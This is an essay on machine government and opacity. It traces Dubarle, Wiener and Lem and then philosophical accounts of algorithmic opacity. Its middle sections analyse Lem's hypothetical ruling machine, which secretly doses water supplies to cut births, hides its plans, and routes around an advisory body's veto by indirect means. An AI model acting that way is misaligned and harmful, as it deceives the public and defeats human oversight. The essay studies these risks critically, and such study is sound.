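# Governing society through machines whose objectives humans cannot inspect

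## The idea of a ruling machine and where it came from

A ruling machine is a machine whose decisions bind a society as a government's do. The idea became a serious topic in the late 1940s, when the first electronic computers appeared alongside the new science of cybernetics. Cybernetics treated machines, animals and sometimes whole societies as systems of the same kind. The French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle described a machine for governing in the newspaper *Le Monde* in 1948. In 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem asked what would happen if a society handed its economy to a machine that nobody, including its designer, could understand.

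### From a room to a society

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a helmsman, which is also the root of "governor", and defined the field as the study of control and communication. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018), a book about Lem's essays, traces the field to wartime work on aiming guns and to seminars at Harvard between 1941 and 1944. Mathematicians, engineers, biologists and doctors at the seminars noticed that the same formulae described certain processes in calculating machines and in nervous systems. The term soon broadened, and the lecture slides *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025) list computer science, information theory, artificial intelligence, robotics, neurophysiology, sociology and psychology among the subjects that now overlap with it.

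The machines and the nervous systems both used feedback, meaning that the effect of each action came back as the input to the next. A household thermostat works this way. The owner sets a dial to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device switches the heating on or off when the reading differs from the dial. The heating changes the temperature, and the sensor then measures the new temperature. A regulator is a device that uses feedback to keep a chosen quantity within limits despite disturbances such as open windows and cold nights. Lem also calls such a device a homeostat. Most owners have never taken the cover off their thermostat and know little more than that the radiators warm up when they turn the dial. To them it is a black box, a device they know only by what goes in and what comes out.

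Feedback can also go wrong, most often because of delay. Suppose a heating and cooling unit is set to 20 degrees, and each hour it changes the room's temperature by the difference between 20 and its reading. With current readings, a room at 18 degrees goes to 20 and stays there. If every reading is an hour old, the unit still brings the room to 20, but the next reading shows 18, so the unit adds two more degrees. The hourly temperatures are then 22, 22, 20, 18, 18, 20, 22, and the delay alone keeps this cycle going indefinitely, even though the unit is working properly.

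Someone could easily extend this idea to an economy. Prices, output or employment would replace the temperature, a statistical office would replace the sensor, and taxes, orders and subsidies would replace the boiler. But an economy differs from a heated room in two ways. A household can agree on 20 degrees, whereas the members of a society disagree about what to control and what the target should be. And people, unlike the air in a room, may change their behaviour because someone has measured it. Wiener gave this second difference as a reason for caution. In passages that Majewski quotes from *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that founded the field, Wiener warned friends who hoped to cure social ills with his methods that the exact sciences had succeeded where the observer barely affects the thing observed, and that this separation is hardest to achieve in the social sciences.

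### Dubarle's machine and Wiener's reply

Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* appeared on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book, under a headline that translates as "Towards the governing machine". In *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the review, Triclot (2010) describes Dubarle as a theologian with a passion for logic and notes that he had little to go on, because almost no machine in the world, and none in France, then deserved to be called a computer.

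Dubarle's review, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, starts with machines for modest tasks, such as searching the world's libraries, predicting where an aircraft under fire will be a moment later, running a postal cheque office and playing chess. All of them, he writes, gather data, work through a set problem and deliver a solution, which they may also carry out. He then imagines a machine that could collect information on production and the market and work out the most probable course of events, given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to a government at that moment. (Wiener's English version translates these measures as "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French more naturally means the steps a government can take, and Triclot's paraphrase, which speaks of the effects of policies, agrees. On that reading, the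 machine compares policies as well as forecasting.) Dubarle then extends the idea to an apparatus of State that would cover the whole system of political decisions, for one country or for the planet.

He argued that this was possible in principle. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but the anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities. A machine could also choose the most favourable decision, at least within limits, because a chess machine does so and government resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with several players who each have moves and interests. The State that owned the machine would be the best-informed player in every game and the only coordinator of all the partial decisions. It could then make anyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, simply by playing well and without violence.

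Dubarle thought the instability of prediction held this back more than the volume of data did. The rules of the human game change while people play it, partly because the players react to the results. His example was the Gallup organisation, which had just failed to foresee Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions would make prediction stable. Either most players remain sufficiently unaware, and skilled players exploit that and perhaps take steps to prolong it, or people willingly leave their decisions to a few privileged players to keep the game steady. He feared that the outcome would be a world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses depended on deliberate injustice, and which any clear-sighted person would find worse than hell.

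Dubarle calls this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, which overstates it, since he derives nothing. Sometimes people who hear a public forecast act in a way that makes it true rather than false. But a weaker version of the worry still holds. If the subjects' reactions spoil the machine's predictions, whoever runs the machine has a motive to keep them uninformed, and the system comes to depend on their ignorance. Dubarle soon softened his warning. By September 1950, as Triclot recounts, he was assuring readers of the journal *Esprit* that the resources for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

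Wiener took the review seriously enough to quote most of its political part. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he replied that the governing machine was far too crude to be frightening as an autonomous ruler, and could not take in the range of possibilities in human life. He feared instead that one person or a bloc of people might use such machines, helpless in themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might even govern without the machines, using techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners applied game theory to military and political strategy.

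According to this reply, the danger comes from the machine's owners rather than the machine itself, which is hard to dispute for the machines of 1950. But the reply depends on those machines being crude, and Wiener called that crudeness the weakness that saves us "so far". A few pages later, he warns against letting a machine decide our conduct unless we have examined the laws of its action and know that its principles are acceptable to us. He adds that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to decide as we would have decided. In that passage, the people in charge may mean no harm, but they make the mistake of handing a choice to a machine they don't understand. Wiener returned to the problem of goals in later work, but both worries are already present here. The worry about owners calls for limits on their power, while the worry about learning machines calls for knowledge of how they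 decide.

### Lem and the *Dialogues*

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was born in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, and trained in medicine before he became known as a science fiction writer. He encountered cybernetics in the seminar of Mieczysław Choynowski, who had written to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books for Polish scholars. Lem later described reading *Cybernetics* slowly with a dictionary, learning English as he read. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 still called the subject a "reactionary pseudoscience", and Majewski repeats Lem's story of sitting before a committee that accused him of smuggling cybernetics into one of his novels for teenagers under the invented name "mechaneuristics". After 1956 the official line reversed, and within a few years the field was in favour across the Soviet bloc.

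Lem wrote his *Dialogues* between 1954 and 1956 and published them in 1957. The book borrows its form from the philosopher George Berkeley and consists of eight conversations between Hylas, an eager believer, and the wiser Philonous. Its full title lists fifteen topics, the fourteenth of which is *maszyny do rządzenia*, machines for governing. Penguin Random House's *Dialogues*, the publisher's page for the first English translation, quotes Lem's later description of the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" that cybernetics had given him.

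Dialogue 7, the longest, is about society. Philonous treats a social order as a set of elements connected by feedback, and looks for delays, which cause oscillation. Under capitalism the important delay is in production. Supply responds late to changes in demand, so the economy swings. Under socialism the feedback loop is too long. Information has to travel from the periphery to the centre and return as instructions, through layers of relay stations. Decisions also tend to "flee up" the hierarchy, until there are more than the small group at the top can process. Philonous compares the result to an organism without reflexes, which would have to control its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry consciously and would have no attention left for anything else. In an essay for the second edition, Lem added that managers lower in the hierarchy, when given an impossible plan, tacitly agree on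 which parts to carry out, and so compete with one another much as firms do, but illegally.

Critics have mostly read the book through this dialogue, as an attack on central planning with the six earlier dialogues as camouflage. Majewski accepts that reading but finds it too limited, because it reduces the *Dialogues* to a political pamphlet that would lose its relevance once its target was gone. He also finds it hard to believe that Lem wrote a whole book about consciousness, personal identity and artificial brains only to hide one chapter in it. Other scholars have read the book differently. In *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema*, Owczarek uses it to discuss the philosophy of mind, and the abstract of *Some Controversies around Technological Rationality in S. Lem's Dialogues* describes a technical kind of reason that works equally well whether or not its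 goal is worthy.

I think — the text of Dialogue 7 favours Majewski too.

The diagnosis concerns slow feedback loops and overloaded centres wherever they occur, and Philonous applies it to capitalism first. If planners fail because they cannot process enough information quickly enough, a machine of far greater capacity looks like the cure, and Philonous goes on to sketch a society free of harmful delays. Lem took up the possibility of such a machine in *Summa Technologiae*, which he wrote in 1963 and published in 1964. Joanna Zylinska's English translation appeared in 2013 (Lem.pl). In the fourth chapter, which has sections on the black box and on the dangers of "electrocracy", Lem argues against putting a machine in charge.

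### Advice, a task, or rule

A society can ask a machine for advice and leave the decision to people, as when a display recommends turning the heating down. It can give the machine a single task, as with a thermostat, and let it act without asking each time, within limits that people set and can change. Or it can let the machine rule, so that its decisions bind everyone across an open-ended range of matters, as they would if a system set the temperature of every home and rationed fuel, wages and housing to keep its figures in balance.

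Dubarle's list contains all of these. The library machine informs a reader, the cheque office machine runs one service, and the apparatus of State covers politics as a whole. Dubarle himself distinguishes machines that yield knowledge from machines that yield decisions, which groups the cheque office with the State. This leaves out a difference of some importance, since a society can return the cheque office to human control without changing anything else.

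The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Dubarle's governing machine begins as a forecaster and, in his account, never needs to issue a command. People follow the plan because the State that owns the machine is so much better informed that refusing would ruin them. Such a machine might formally remain an adviser to the State or to the citizens, but its output would bind them in practice. To tell whether a machine advises or rules, one has to ask both who signs the decision and whether anyone could realistically decide otherwise.

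### How it decides and what it aims at

Wiener's demand that people examine the laws of a machine's action, and know that its principles are acceptable, requires two kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. The first is knowledge of how the machine reaches its decisions, which several kinds of opacity can prevent. The second is knowledge of the machine's objective, meaning the ranking of outcomes that its choices actually follow, including in situations it has not yet encountered. The objective may differ from the stated goal, which is what the builders wrote down or announced.

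A tenant who can't see inside a thermostat can still have a fair idea of its aim, because the room keeps returning to 20 degrees. But a more elaborate thermostat might hold the room at 20 degrees always, only while somebody is at home, or only while fuel stays below a certain price. If the tenant never went away that winter and fuel stayed below that price, the season's readings would fit all three aims equally well. The difference would show only when the tenant went away or the price rose. Taking off the cover would settle the question for a device this simple. It might not for a complicated enough machine, because an engineer could trace what every part does and still be unable to work out which outcomes the whole machine would bring about in untried circumstances.

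## Lem's argument against a machine ruler

In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem imagines a designer who builds a machine without a complete plan and never finds out how it works. This designer knows less than an engineer who can trace every part of a machine but still cannot predict what it will do. In the fourth chapter, Lem puts such machines in charge of a steel mill and then of a whole economy, and he ends by calling machine rule "possible yet undesirable".

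### Devices that nobody needs to understand

Lem starts from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea of an "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would do for thinking what a crane does for lifting. Its designer would have to build something cleverer than himself, but a programme written in advance would limit the machine to what he could already work out. Lem suggests doing without one. He describes an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to single-celled ciliates and influenced their movements with a magnet. The magnetic field was the input and the ciliates' behaviour was the output. Lem admits he knows no use for this arrangement, but its builders had made a working system out of parts they could not have designed. He compares them to a person who jumps a ditch without first calculating the forces.

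People once knew what tools such as the hammer and the bow were for and how they worked. Today no single person understands every device, but society as a whole still does, because somebody knows the design of each one. Lem expects cybernetics to produce black boxes, devices that nobody understands. They could regulate a factory, the circulation of goods, transport or the treatment of an illness. Under what cyberneticists call the law of requisite variety, only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, so Lem thinks the regulator of an economy would have to be a black box.

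### The steel mill

Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in industry, proposed a steel mill with a "brain". The brain would reorganise the mill whenever something pushed it off balance, keeping production efficient and steady through changes in the supply of coal, ore and workers or in the demand for steel. Beer modelled it on a living organism. Lem reports that some experts complained that the model lacked "religion", apparently meaning any standard of value beyond staying alive. An organism tries to survive however much it harms other organisms. That standard leaves open whether the mill may ruin its competitors, whether it should maximise output or profit, and whether it should become a plastics factory if the world stops needing steel, and why it should choose plastics.

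Beer answered that a board of private owners sits above the brain and makes the highest decisions, which the brain carries out in the best way. Lem thinks this only seems to remove morality from the box, because the brain will still dismiss workers or cut their pay whenever the efficiency of the whole mill requires it.

Lem turns this into a dilemma. If the brain must stop for a manager's decision on every choice with moral weight, such as whether to bankrupt a weakened competitor, the mill no longer regulates itself. The manager also has to judge with little help, because nobody can question the brain about the social consequences of each step. If the brain acts alone, it affects people's lives in ways that its builders did not fully foresee. A single mill that did its job too well could bankrupt all its rivals and bring down the national economy.

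Lem doesn't discuss a possible middle way, in which the owners could make the brain stop at thresholds that anybody can check, such as whenever it proposes to dismiss more than fifty people. That would catch harms in the mill's own outputs but miss harms further away, and Lem gives a reason to expect harm to move there. If the builders write labour law into the brain's "axiomatic kernel", the fixed rules from which its behaviour starts, it may treat workers better and press harder on competitors, or on steel producers abroad. A brain that took everybody's interests into account would be a different device and would produce steel less efficiently.

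To regulate the regulators, Lem next places a "Regulator of the Highest Kind" over the mills. Its programme has the force of legislation. It makes the lower boxes observe labour law and deal fairly with competitors, and it aims to eliminate unemployment. Lem accepts that somebody could build this ruling machine. He expects it to learn from its mistakes, but it must make them first, perhaps leading the country through a series of terrible crises before pulling it out. However much it learns, it will always act on partial knowledge. It might also report that its instructions conflict, because a government cannot automate production profitably and cut unemployment without other measures, such as paying to retrain people who lose their jobs.

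### The drinking water

Suppose the machine has balanced the economy, with a high standard of living. Its forecasting part then detects that the population is growing faster than the economy's ability to meet people's needs. With invented figures, if output grows by 1 per cent a year and the population by 2 per cent, output per person falls by about a quarter in thirty years. A regulator that has to keep output per person up can act on either output or population, and the ratio itself gives it no reason to prefer one.

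At this point the machine receives information about a chemical that reduces fertility without harming health. A woman who takes it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. The machine decides to add minute doses to every water supply in the country. The plan depends on secrecy, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells, and the birth rate would recover. The machine therefore has to choose between telling the public, which would resist, and keeping silent for the common good. Lem calls such secret rule "cryptocracy". Dubarle had feared the same dependence on people's ignorance.

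Anyone who heard of this plan would understand the chemical, the dose and the purpose at once, so the public's problem is secrecy and has little to do with the complexity of the machine. Lem adds two safeguards against secrecy. The programme obliges the machine to publish all the changes it intends to make, and a human advisory body can pull a "safety brake", which it does in this case, keeping the chemical out of the water.

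Lem expects that in most cases the advisory body will not know whether to use the brake. If it brakes too often, the machine no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests the body would represent. Lem thinks that in the United States of his day it would have blocked free health care and a pension system. He compares President Kennedy to a "box" that proposed these reforms before somebody pulled the brake.

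After a few vetoes, the machine may instead encourage late marriage or arrange the economy so that small families are better off. If these fail, it will look for less direct methods.

### The two medicines

Lem illustrates a roundabout method with a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also, at a certain point in the treatment, causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene lowers fertility only when combined with another mutated gene, which comes from a medicine that many men already take for baldness. The machine finds that use of the tooth medicine correlates with slower population growth, so it promotes that medicine by every means it has. Over time the two genes spread and combine more often, and fewer children are born.

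Lem is not quite consistent about what the machine discloses. He first says it hasn't informed anyone of its plan because it does not know what it is doing and only looks for statistical connections among millions of social phenomena. He then says it does notify the advisory body of the correlation. The scientists on that body test the tooth medicine on animals and conclude that it does not reduce fertility. They miss the effect because animals don't take medicine for baldness. In this version the disclosure rule works as intended, since the machine passes on everything it has, which is only a correlation.

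Some invented figures show how the machine and the scientists can both be right about what they measured. Suppose that 40 per cent of people have the mutation from the baldness medicine, that the two mutations spread independently, and that anyone with both has half as many children as other people. While 10 per cent have the tooth mutation, 4 per cent have both, and births are 2 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. Once 80 per cent have the tooth mutation, 32 per cent have both, and births are 16 per cent lower. In the laboratory, no animal has the baldness mutation, so none has both, however much tooth medicine the scientists give them. (Lem makes the genes recessive, which complicates the arithmetic but leaves the pattern as it is.)

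Lem writes that after a hundred years people might discover that prosperity had come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general fall in intelligence, because intelligent people make the machine's work harder and it would tend to reduce their number. The builders could not have written rules in advance against every such result. Lem presents this as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the ruling machine, although he describes what could happen without showing that it would. Lem.pl compares the futures in the book to the peaks in an Alpine climbing guide, whose author does not claim that everyone must reach all of them.

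Majewski attributes the collapse to the machine's strict rationality, human irrationality and a practically infinite number of parameters. He finds the comparison with a centrally planned economy hard to resist, though he doubts that Lem intended it this time. In the medicine case, however, the number of parameters is enough to cause the disaster without any human irrationality. People look after their teeth and hair, the machine follows a real correlation, and the scientists run a sensible experiment.

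### Lem's three reasons, and what he still allows

In the section that follows, "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem gives three reasons why the black box fails as a regulator of society. The first is that a machine that takes over an existing society also takes over the laws by which that society behaves. It can choose only among the states those laws allow, just as evolution could not produce a whale as agile as a flea. If capitalism tends to swing between boom and slump, the machine may conclude that it has to nationalise industry or halve profits, and Lem asks the reader to imagine how the owners of Beer's steel mill would react. If the machine cannot touch private ownership, it has fewer measures available, and force may be the only way to keep the system stable. Lem compares this to holding up a collapsing building with iron clamps, and says that tyranny, absolutism and fascism arose in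 this way.

Lem's examples are all forms of human rule, so this reason isn't specific to machines. Any government that had to stabilise a system without addressing the cause of its instability would face the same pressure to use force.

Lem's second reason starts from the regulator's point of view, in which the parts of a system need to know only what keeps it running. This is no problem in a machine or an organism, but people want to know about their society as a whole as well as their own tasks. Lem concludes that the black box "aims at various forms of cryptocracy" and that this makes any social order with a ruling machine undesirable.

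That claim is stronger than his premises support. A regulator that pursues only its target has no reason of its own to keep people informed, and in the drinking-water case it has a reason to hide its decision from them. But many measures work only if people know about them. A cash reward for small families, for example, can influence only couples who have heard of it, and Lem himself lists a measure of this kind. The machine would therefore hide some decisions and publicize others, depending on what served its target.

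Under the same heading, Lem considers a society that its members have designed from the start, with the help of sociological research, so that the machine doesn't inherit an unstable system. The society's aims and the machine's would match at first. But Lem points out that a society's goals change over time, so the two could later conflict.

The third reason concerns freedom. A society can change in more ways than a living organism or even biological evolution can, and it may suddenly become a different kind of society. Lem therefore distinguishes a machine that regulates a given system from one that could turn the system into another if it decided that this was necessary. He doesn't spell out the consequence, but it seems that the first machine would work against changes people might want, while the second would decide the largest political questions for them. People want to choose their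 own system and economy, and what their society should aim for. Lem's example is the choice between exploring space and redesigning the human body.

Lem still accepts machines in public life for single economic or administrative tasks, and for modelling social processes to learn the laws by which they change. He wants a "cybernetic sociology" that would compare historical societies and look for a good balance between rules and personal freedom. Its scientists would use black boxes as an experimental training ground for questions too complex to answer unaided. Lem thinks humans should always make the decision and the plan of action. By the end of the chapter, however, he has doubts about whether the use of machines would stay limited to single tasks.

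Lem concludes by saying what a society should do, but the media theorist Bogna Konior (2023) writes that *Summa* sets out to avoid an ethical perspective and takes a detached look at the role of technology in human evolution. That description fits much of the book, and Lem even introduces the steel mill by calling morality arbitrary in the way that geometry is, since both depend on axioms that people could reject. His conclusion is compatible with this detachment if "undesirable" means roughly "contrary to what people want", and he does argue from what people want.

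### The argument in numbered premises

Lem mixes examples with principles and doesn't list his premises. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only a very complex regulator can keep a complex society within chosen limits.
2. Nobody can know how such a regulator arrives at its outputs.
3. The regulator acts on partial knowledge. It uses correlations that serve its target, whether or not it has identified their causes.
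4. Its builders cannot list in advance every outcome that it should avoid.
5. It will therefore sometimes reach its target by means that people would reject if they understood them.
6. Disclosure and a human veto will not reliably prevent this, because the regulator can disclose only what it has registered, and the people with the veto often cannot tell a harmful measure from a harmless one.
7. A society's goals change, and may come into conflict with the goals that the regulator serves.
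8. People want to understand the society they live in, and to choose its form and its goals themselves.
9. A society should therefore not hand its government to such a machine, even if it could.

The argument from harm uses premises 3 to 6. The points about changing goals and self-government do not depend on it, so a critic who refuted it would still have to answer them.

### Which premises need opacity

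If Lem's black box had been a machine whose every rule anyone could read, the scientists on the advisory body still would not have learned about the two genes in the medicine case. They would have found an entry stating that the tooth medicine goes together with fewer births, and a rule telling the machine to promote whatever slows population growth. But they already had the correlation and knew what the machine was for. They needed to understand human heredity, and the machine contained no information about genes.

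The premises about partial knowledge (3) and the impossibility of a complete list of forbidden outcomes (4) hold even if the machine is transparent, as does the conclusion drawn from them (5). The premise about disclosure and veto (6) depends partly on opacity. Lem's machine might delay marriages by changing the rules for housing. An advisory body that could read the machine would see that the new rules were meant to reduce births, while one that could not would see only a housing policy. Opacity makes the harm harder to detect but does not cause it. Each veto also removes a method that somebody recognised as harmful, so the methods that get through are increasingly those that nobody recognised as harmful.

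One objection is that human governments also act on partial knowledge. Lem cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as evidence that his medicine case is not far-fetched. But no ruling machine was involved in that disaster, so the example counts against human institutions at least as much as against machines. Answering the objection requires a reason why a machine ruler would be worse, and the medicine case provides one. When a health ministry approves a medicine with a hidden side effect, the side effect is an accident, and an unexplained fall in births would alarm officials. Lem's machine promotes the medicine because it reduces births, so the fall would show that its policy was working. This difference would remain even if everyone could read the machine's rules.

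The premise that goals change (7) also makes no mention of opacity, but it depends on an assumption Lem leaves unstated, that society cannot change the machine's target. A household that changes its mind about the temperature turns the dial on the thermostat, and no conflict arises. A society could do the same with a ruling machine if it kept control of the target. In Lem's story the advisory body can block the machine's actions but cannot change its target, so when it blocks the chemical in the water, the machine looks for another way to reach the same target. If the body had been able to tell the machine to accept a lower standard of living, or to raise output instead, the machine would have stopped looking for ways to cut births.

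A defender of Lem can answer that this concedes most of his point. If people set the machine's target, revise it when they like and decide which means are acceptable, they still govern, and the machine carries out the kind of task he allows. The premise then applies to machines whose targets people can no longer revise, or can revise only slowly and after a fight over who sets them. The premise is strong for those machines, and transparency does not weaken it, because people may understand exactly what a machine is pursuing and object for that reason.

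A transparent machine would satisfy only part of the wish to understand one's society and to choose its form (8). Citizens could understand every rule and still have no say in any of them. The technology critic Morozov makes a similar objection to government by data collection in *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*. He argues that such government treats disagreement as an unfortunate leftover that more data will clear up, when disagreement comes from conflicts of economic interest and ideology. If he is right, seeing the machine's workings more clearly would not settle whether a society should explore space or redesign the body, because the citizens disagree about what they want.

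*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. It criticises the assumption that an algorithm's politics lies hidden in its code or training data, so that access to them becomes the main political remedy. According to the paper, this assumption confuses how a system works with what is at stake. The drinking-water plan supports the distinction, since people who learned exactly how the plan worked would still have to argue about whether anyone may do such a thing. Inspection remains useful, though, because citizens cannot argue about a plan they have no means of discovering.

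Lem's appeal to what people want also has a weakness. If machine rule is undesirable only because people want to decide for themselves, the objection fails once they stop wanting to. A regulator might even encourage this, since a population with no interest in politics would be easier to keep in balance, as a less intelligent one would be in Lem's example. Lem could reply that the people choosing whether to install the machine do want to decide for themselves, and that theirs are the wishes that matter at that point. This is reasonable, but it gives later generations no grounds for complaint if they grow up content.

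### A machine that models causes

Lem's machine goes wrong by following correlations, but a machine that could tell causes from coincidences would still not be safe from the medicine case, because the tooth medicine really does lower the number of births in that population. Such a machine could supply the medicine to towns picked by lot, withhold it from others, and compare the numbers of births over a generation. This would keep it from mistaking a coincidence for an effect if, for instance, the medicine happened to sell best in towns with many old people. In Lem's case, a well-run experiment would confirm the effect and give the machine better grounds for continuing.

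To avoid this outcome, the machine would need to know that each medicine alters a gene and that the two altered genes together reduce fertility. Lem says that it does not know such causes "or does not have to know" them. The second phrase matters because a machine whose only task is to keep up living standards can use a method that works without knowing why it works. Its builders would have to make it look for causes and also tell it that altering people's genes matters, and the second instruction is one more item on the list that they cannot complete in advance.

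If the machine does learn the mechanism, the disclosure rule lets the advisory body hear about the mutations before the medicine spreads, which would be an improvement. But a machine that can foresee the effect of the medicine can presumably also foresee that people will refuse it once the mutations are announced. The machine then faces the same situation as in the drinking-water case. The advisory body stops the plan if the disclosure rule holds. If the machine can find a way round the rule, the medicine case becomes a case of cryptocracy, which it was not while the machine was ignorant of the mechanism.

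Causal knowledge would also remain partial. A machine with a complete model of the genetics of fertility might have no model of what happens to old people who depend on their children for care, and so could cause a different disaster. Better causal models would therefore prevent some, perhaps very many, failures of the kind Lem describes, but they would not show that the premise of partial knowledge (3) is false.

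### From "need not know" to "cannot know"

Lem's claims about opacity grow stronger as the chapter proceeds. He first describes a regulator for a single process and writes that its designer will not know how it works, "not because it will be impossible to find out" but mainly because nobody will need to. When he discusses the steel mill, he says that nobody knows the inner states of a black box "by definition". Once the box governs an economy, he says that "no one can know" its algorithm.

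If people don't know how the machine works only because they haven't needed to, a society can refuse to appoint it until its builders have found out. But if nobody can know, the society has to choose between an opaque machine ruler and no machine ruler.

The definition of a black box does not justify Lem's step from the weaker claim to the stronger one. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives the classical cybernetic definition, in which observers can test hypotheses about the inside of the box but cannot take it apart. By definition, then, nobody can look inside a black box, but this does not establish that a particular machine is one, and engineers can usually open a machine they have built in a workshop.

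Before he reaches the stronger claim, Lem argues that a brain or a society has no algorithm, by which he means a repeatable recipe that lets people predict every stage of a process. His reason is that a brain or a society need not behave the same way when it meets the same situation twice, and he later describes the economic ruler in the same terms. But a device can behave unpredictably and still be easy to understand. A person who knows everything about a fair die cannot predict the next throw but can say exactly how likely each result is. If a machine chose between two policies by throwing a die, an inspector could find the die and read the policies. Towards the end of the chapter, Lem himself allows for an algorithm in which chance enters at every step, which weakens the inference that a process involving chance has no algorithm people could know.

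Lem later makes a better argument, based on size, about a different kind of machine. A machine that worked out a theory of society might express it in equations too long for anyone to hold in mind. It could simplify them, but Lem fears that every simplified version would lose some of the content and still be too complicated for people to grasp. If the same holds for the workings of a ruling machine, nobody could survey them as a whole. People might still be able to answer a narrower question, such as whether the machine chose a particular housing policy to reduce births. An advisory body deciding whether to pull the brake would need that narrower answer, and could often manage without understanding the rest.

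## What it means that a machine cannot be inspected

An advisory body that asks why a machine chose a housing policy can fail to get an answer for several reasons. The machine's owners may refuse to tell it. They may hand over everything, but in a form that only specialists can read. Or the specialists may read all of it and still be unable to work out why the machine chose this policy over the others. People use the word "opaque" for all of these cases, although a court order that overcame the owners' refusal would not help specialists who can't explain the choice.

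### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and scale

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of algorithms, distinguished these three sources of opacity in a 2016 article. John Danaher summarised the article on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), where he admitted that he had been confusing the three and called them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

Opacity is intentional when somebody hides the workings from the people they affect. Lem's plan for the drinking water was opaque in this way, and publication would have ended the opacity. Illiterate opacity arises when only people with technical training can understand the workings. Publication doesn't remove it, but citizens can hire an expert they trust, as they do with a contract or an X-ray.

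Intrinsic opacity remains even when experts have full access. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell's explanation that machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once, while people reason on a smaller scale and in terms of meanings. A learning program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its results improve. Nothing in that process makes any one number stand for something people have a word for, such as overcrowding. An official could print every number in a model that ranks families for housing and find none that stands for overcrowding, even if overcrowding strongly affected the rankings.

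Publishing a machine's code may therefore only replace one obstacle with another. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*, presents ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. It criticises the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys offered two definitions of opacity, with computer simulations in mind. San Pedro compares them in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Much the same difference separates Lem's claim that nobody will need to know how the black box works from his claim that nobody can know. Ordinary opacity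 can end when an engineer looks inside the machine, but essential opacity lasts as long as the engineer's mental capacities stay the same.

Both definitions mention a knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that when people discuss AI, they sometimes use "opacity" to mean a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the person facing it. San Pedro treats opacity as relative to the knower and a matter of degree, so the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque to someone who learns more about it.

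Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are so fast and complex. Creel answers that the difficulty is the number of steps, not their speed, since a programmer can examine a calculation after it has finished. An ordinary computer can complete a billion steps in about a second. An inspector who checked one step per second, eight hours a day, every day, would need 95 years to check them all.

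It is also unclear which steps she would have to check. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what the "relevant elements" are. If scientists divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, such as the state of the model at each date, they can read the result of each step in the output. If they divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that anybody needs to know each one. Other philosophers have tried to repair the definition by asking whether people can check the whole calculation by hand. The computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, fails that test because a computer had to examine more than a thousand configurations. Yet mathematicians understand a good deal about that calculation, because they know what the computer was checking and why it mattered.

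Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the advisory body better than Humphreys's does, because the body needs to know the reason for a single policy.

### Rules, code and runs

Creel asks what skilled people with full access can know about a computation, and she distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

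Suppose a city allocates flats by points, with two points for each child and one for each year on the waiting list. A family that has waited twelve years gets only two points for waiting. The program may be keeping only the last digit of the number of years. Somebody who understood the code could find this error, but it would not appear in the published rules. Or a clerk may have typed 2 instead of 12. The rules and the code would then both be correct, and the mistake would appear only in the record of that run.

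Creel gives real examples of both kinds of fault. Cosmologists compared two standard software packages that should have given the same results, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. In telescopes carried by balloons, the problem arises during the run, when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Creel also counts biased input as a problem with the run. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same offences, a risk score based on earlier arrests will reproduce the difference, and nobody will see this by reading the algorithm.

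Creel mainly argues that people can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An observer who has a small neural network's input and internal numbers could trace every artificial neuron's response and predict how the network will classify a picture. The observer would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know why the network classifies pictures as it does. Creel adds that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system has learned. Engineers usually know the first very well, since they wrote it. The builders of a ruling machine could therefore truthfully say that they understand its algorithm while having little idea how it decides.

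People need different kinds of knowledge depending on what they have to do. The family in the example needs the record of its own case, a programmer correcting the fault needs to understand the code, and a parliament deciding whether to keep the points system needs the rules.

### Knowing the steps and knowing the aim

This section has so far described how a machine gets from an input to a decision. The machine's objective is a separate matter, as the examples of a chess program and a licensing office illustrate.

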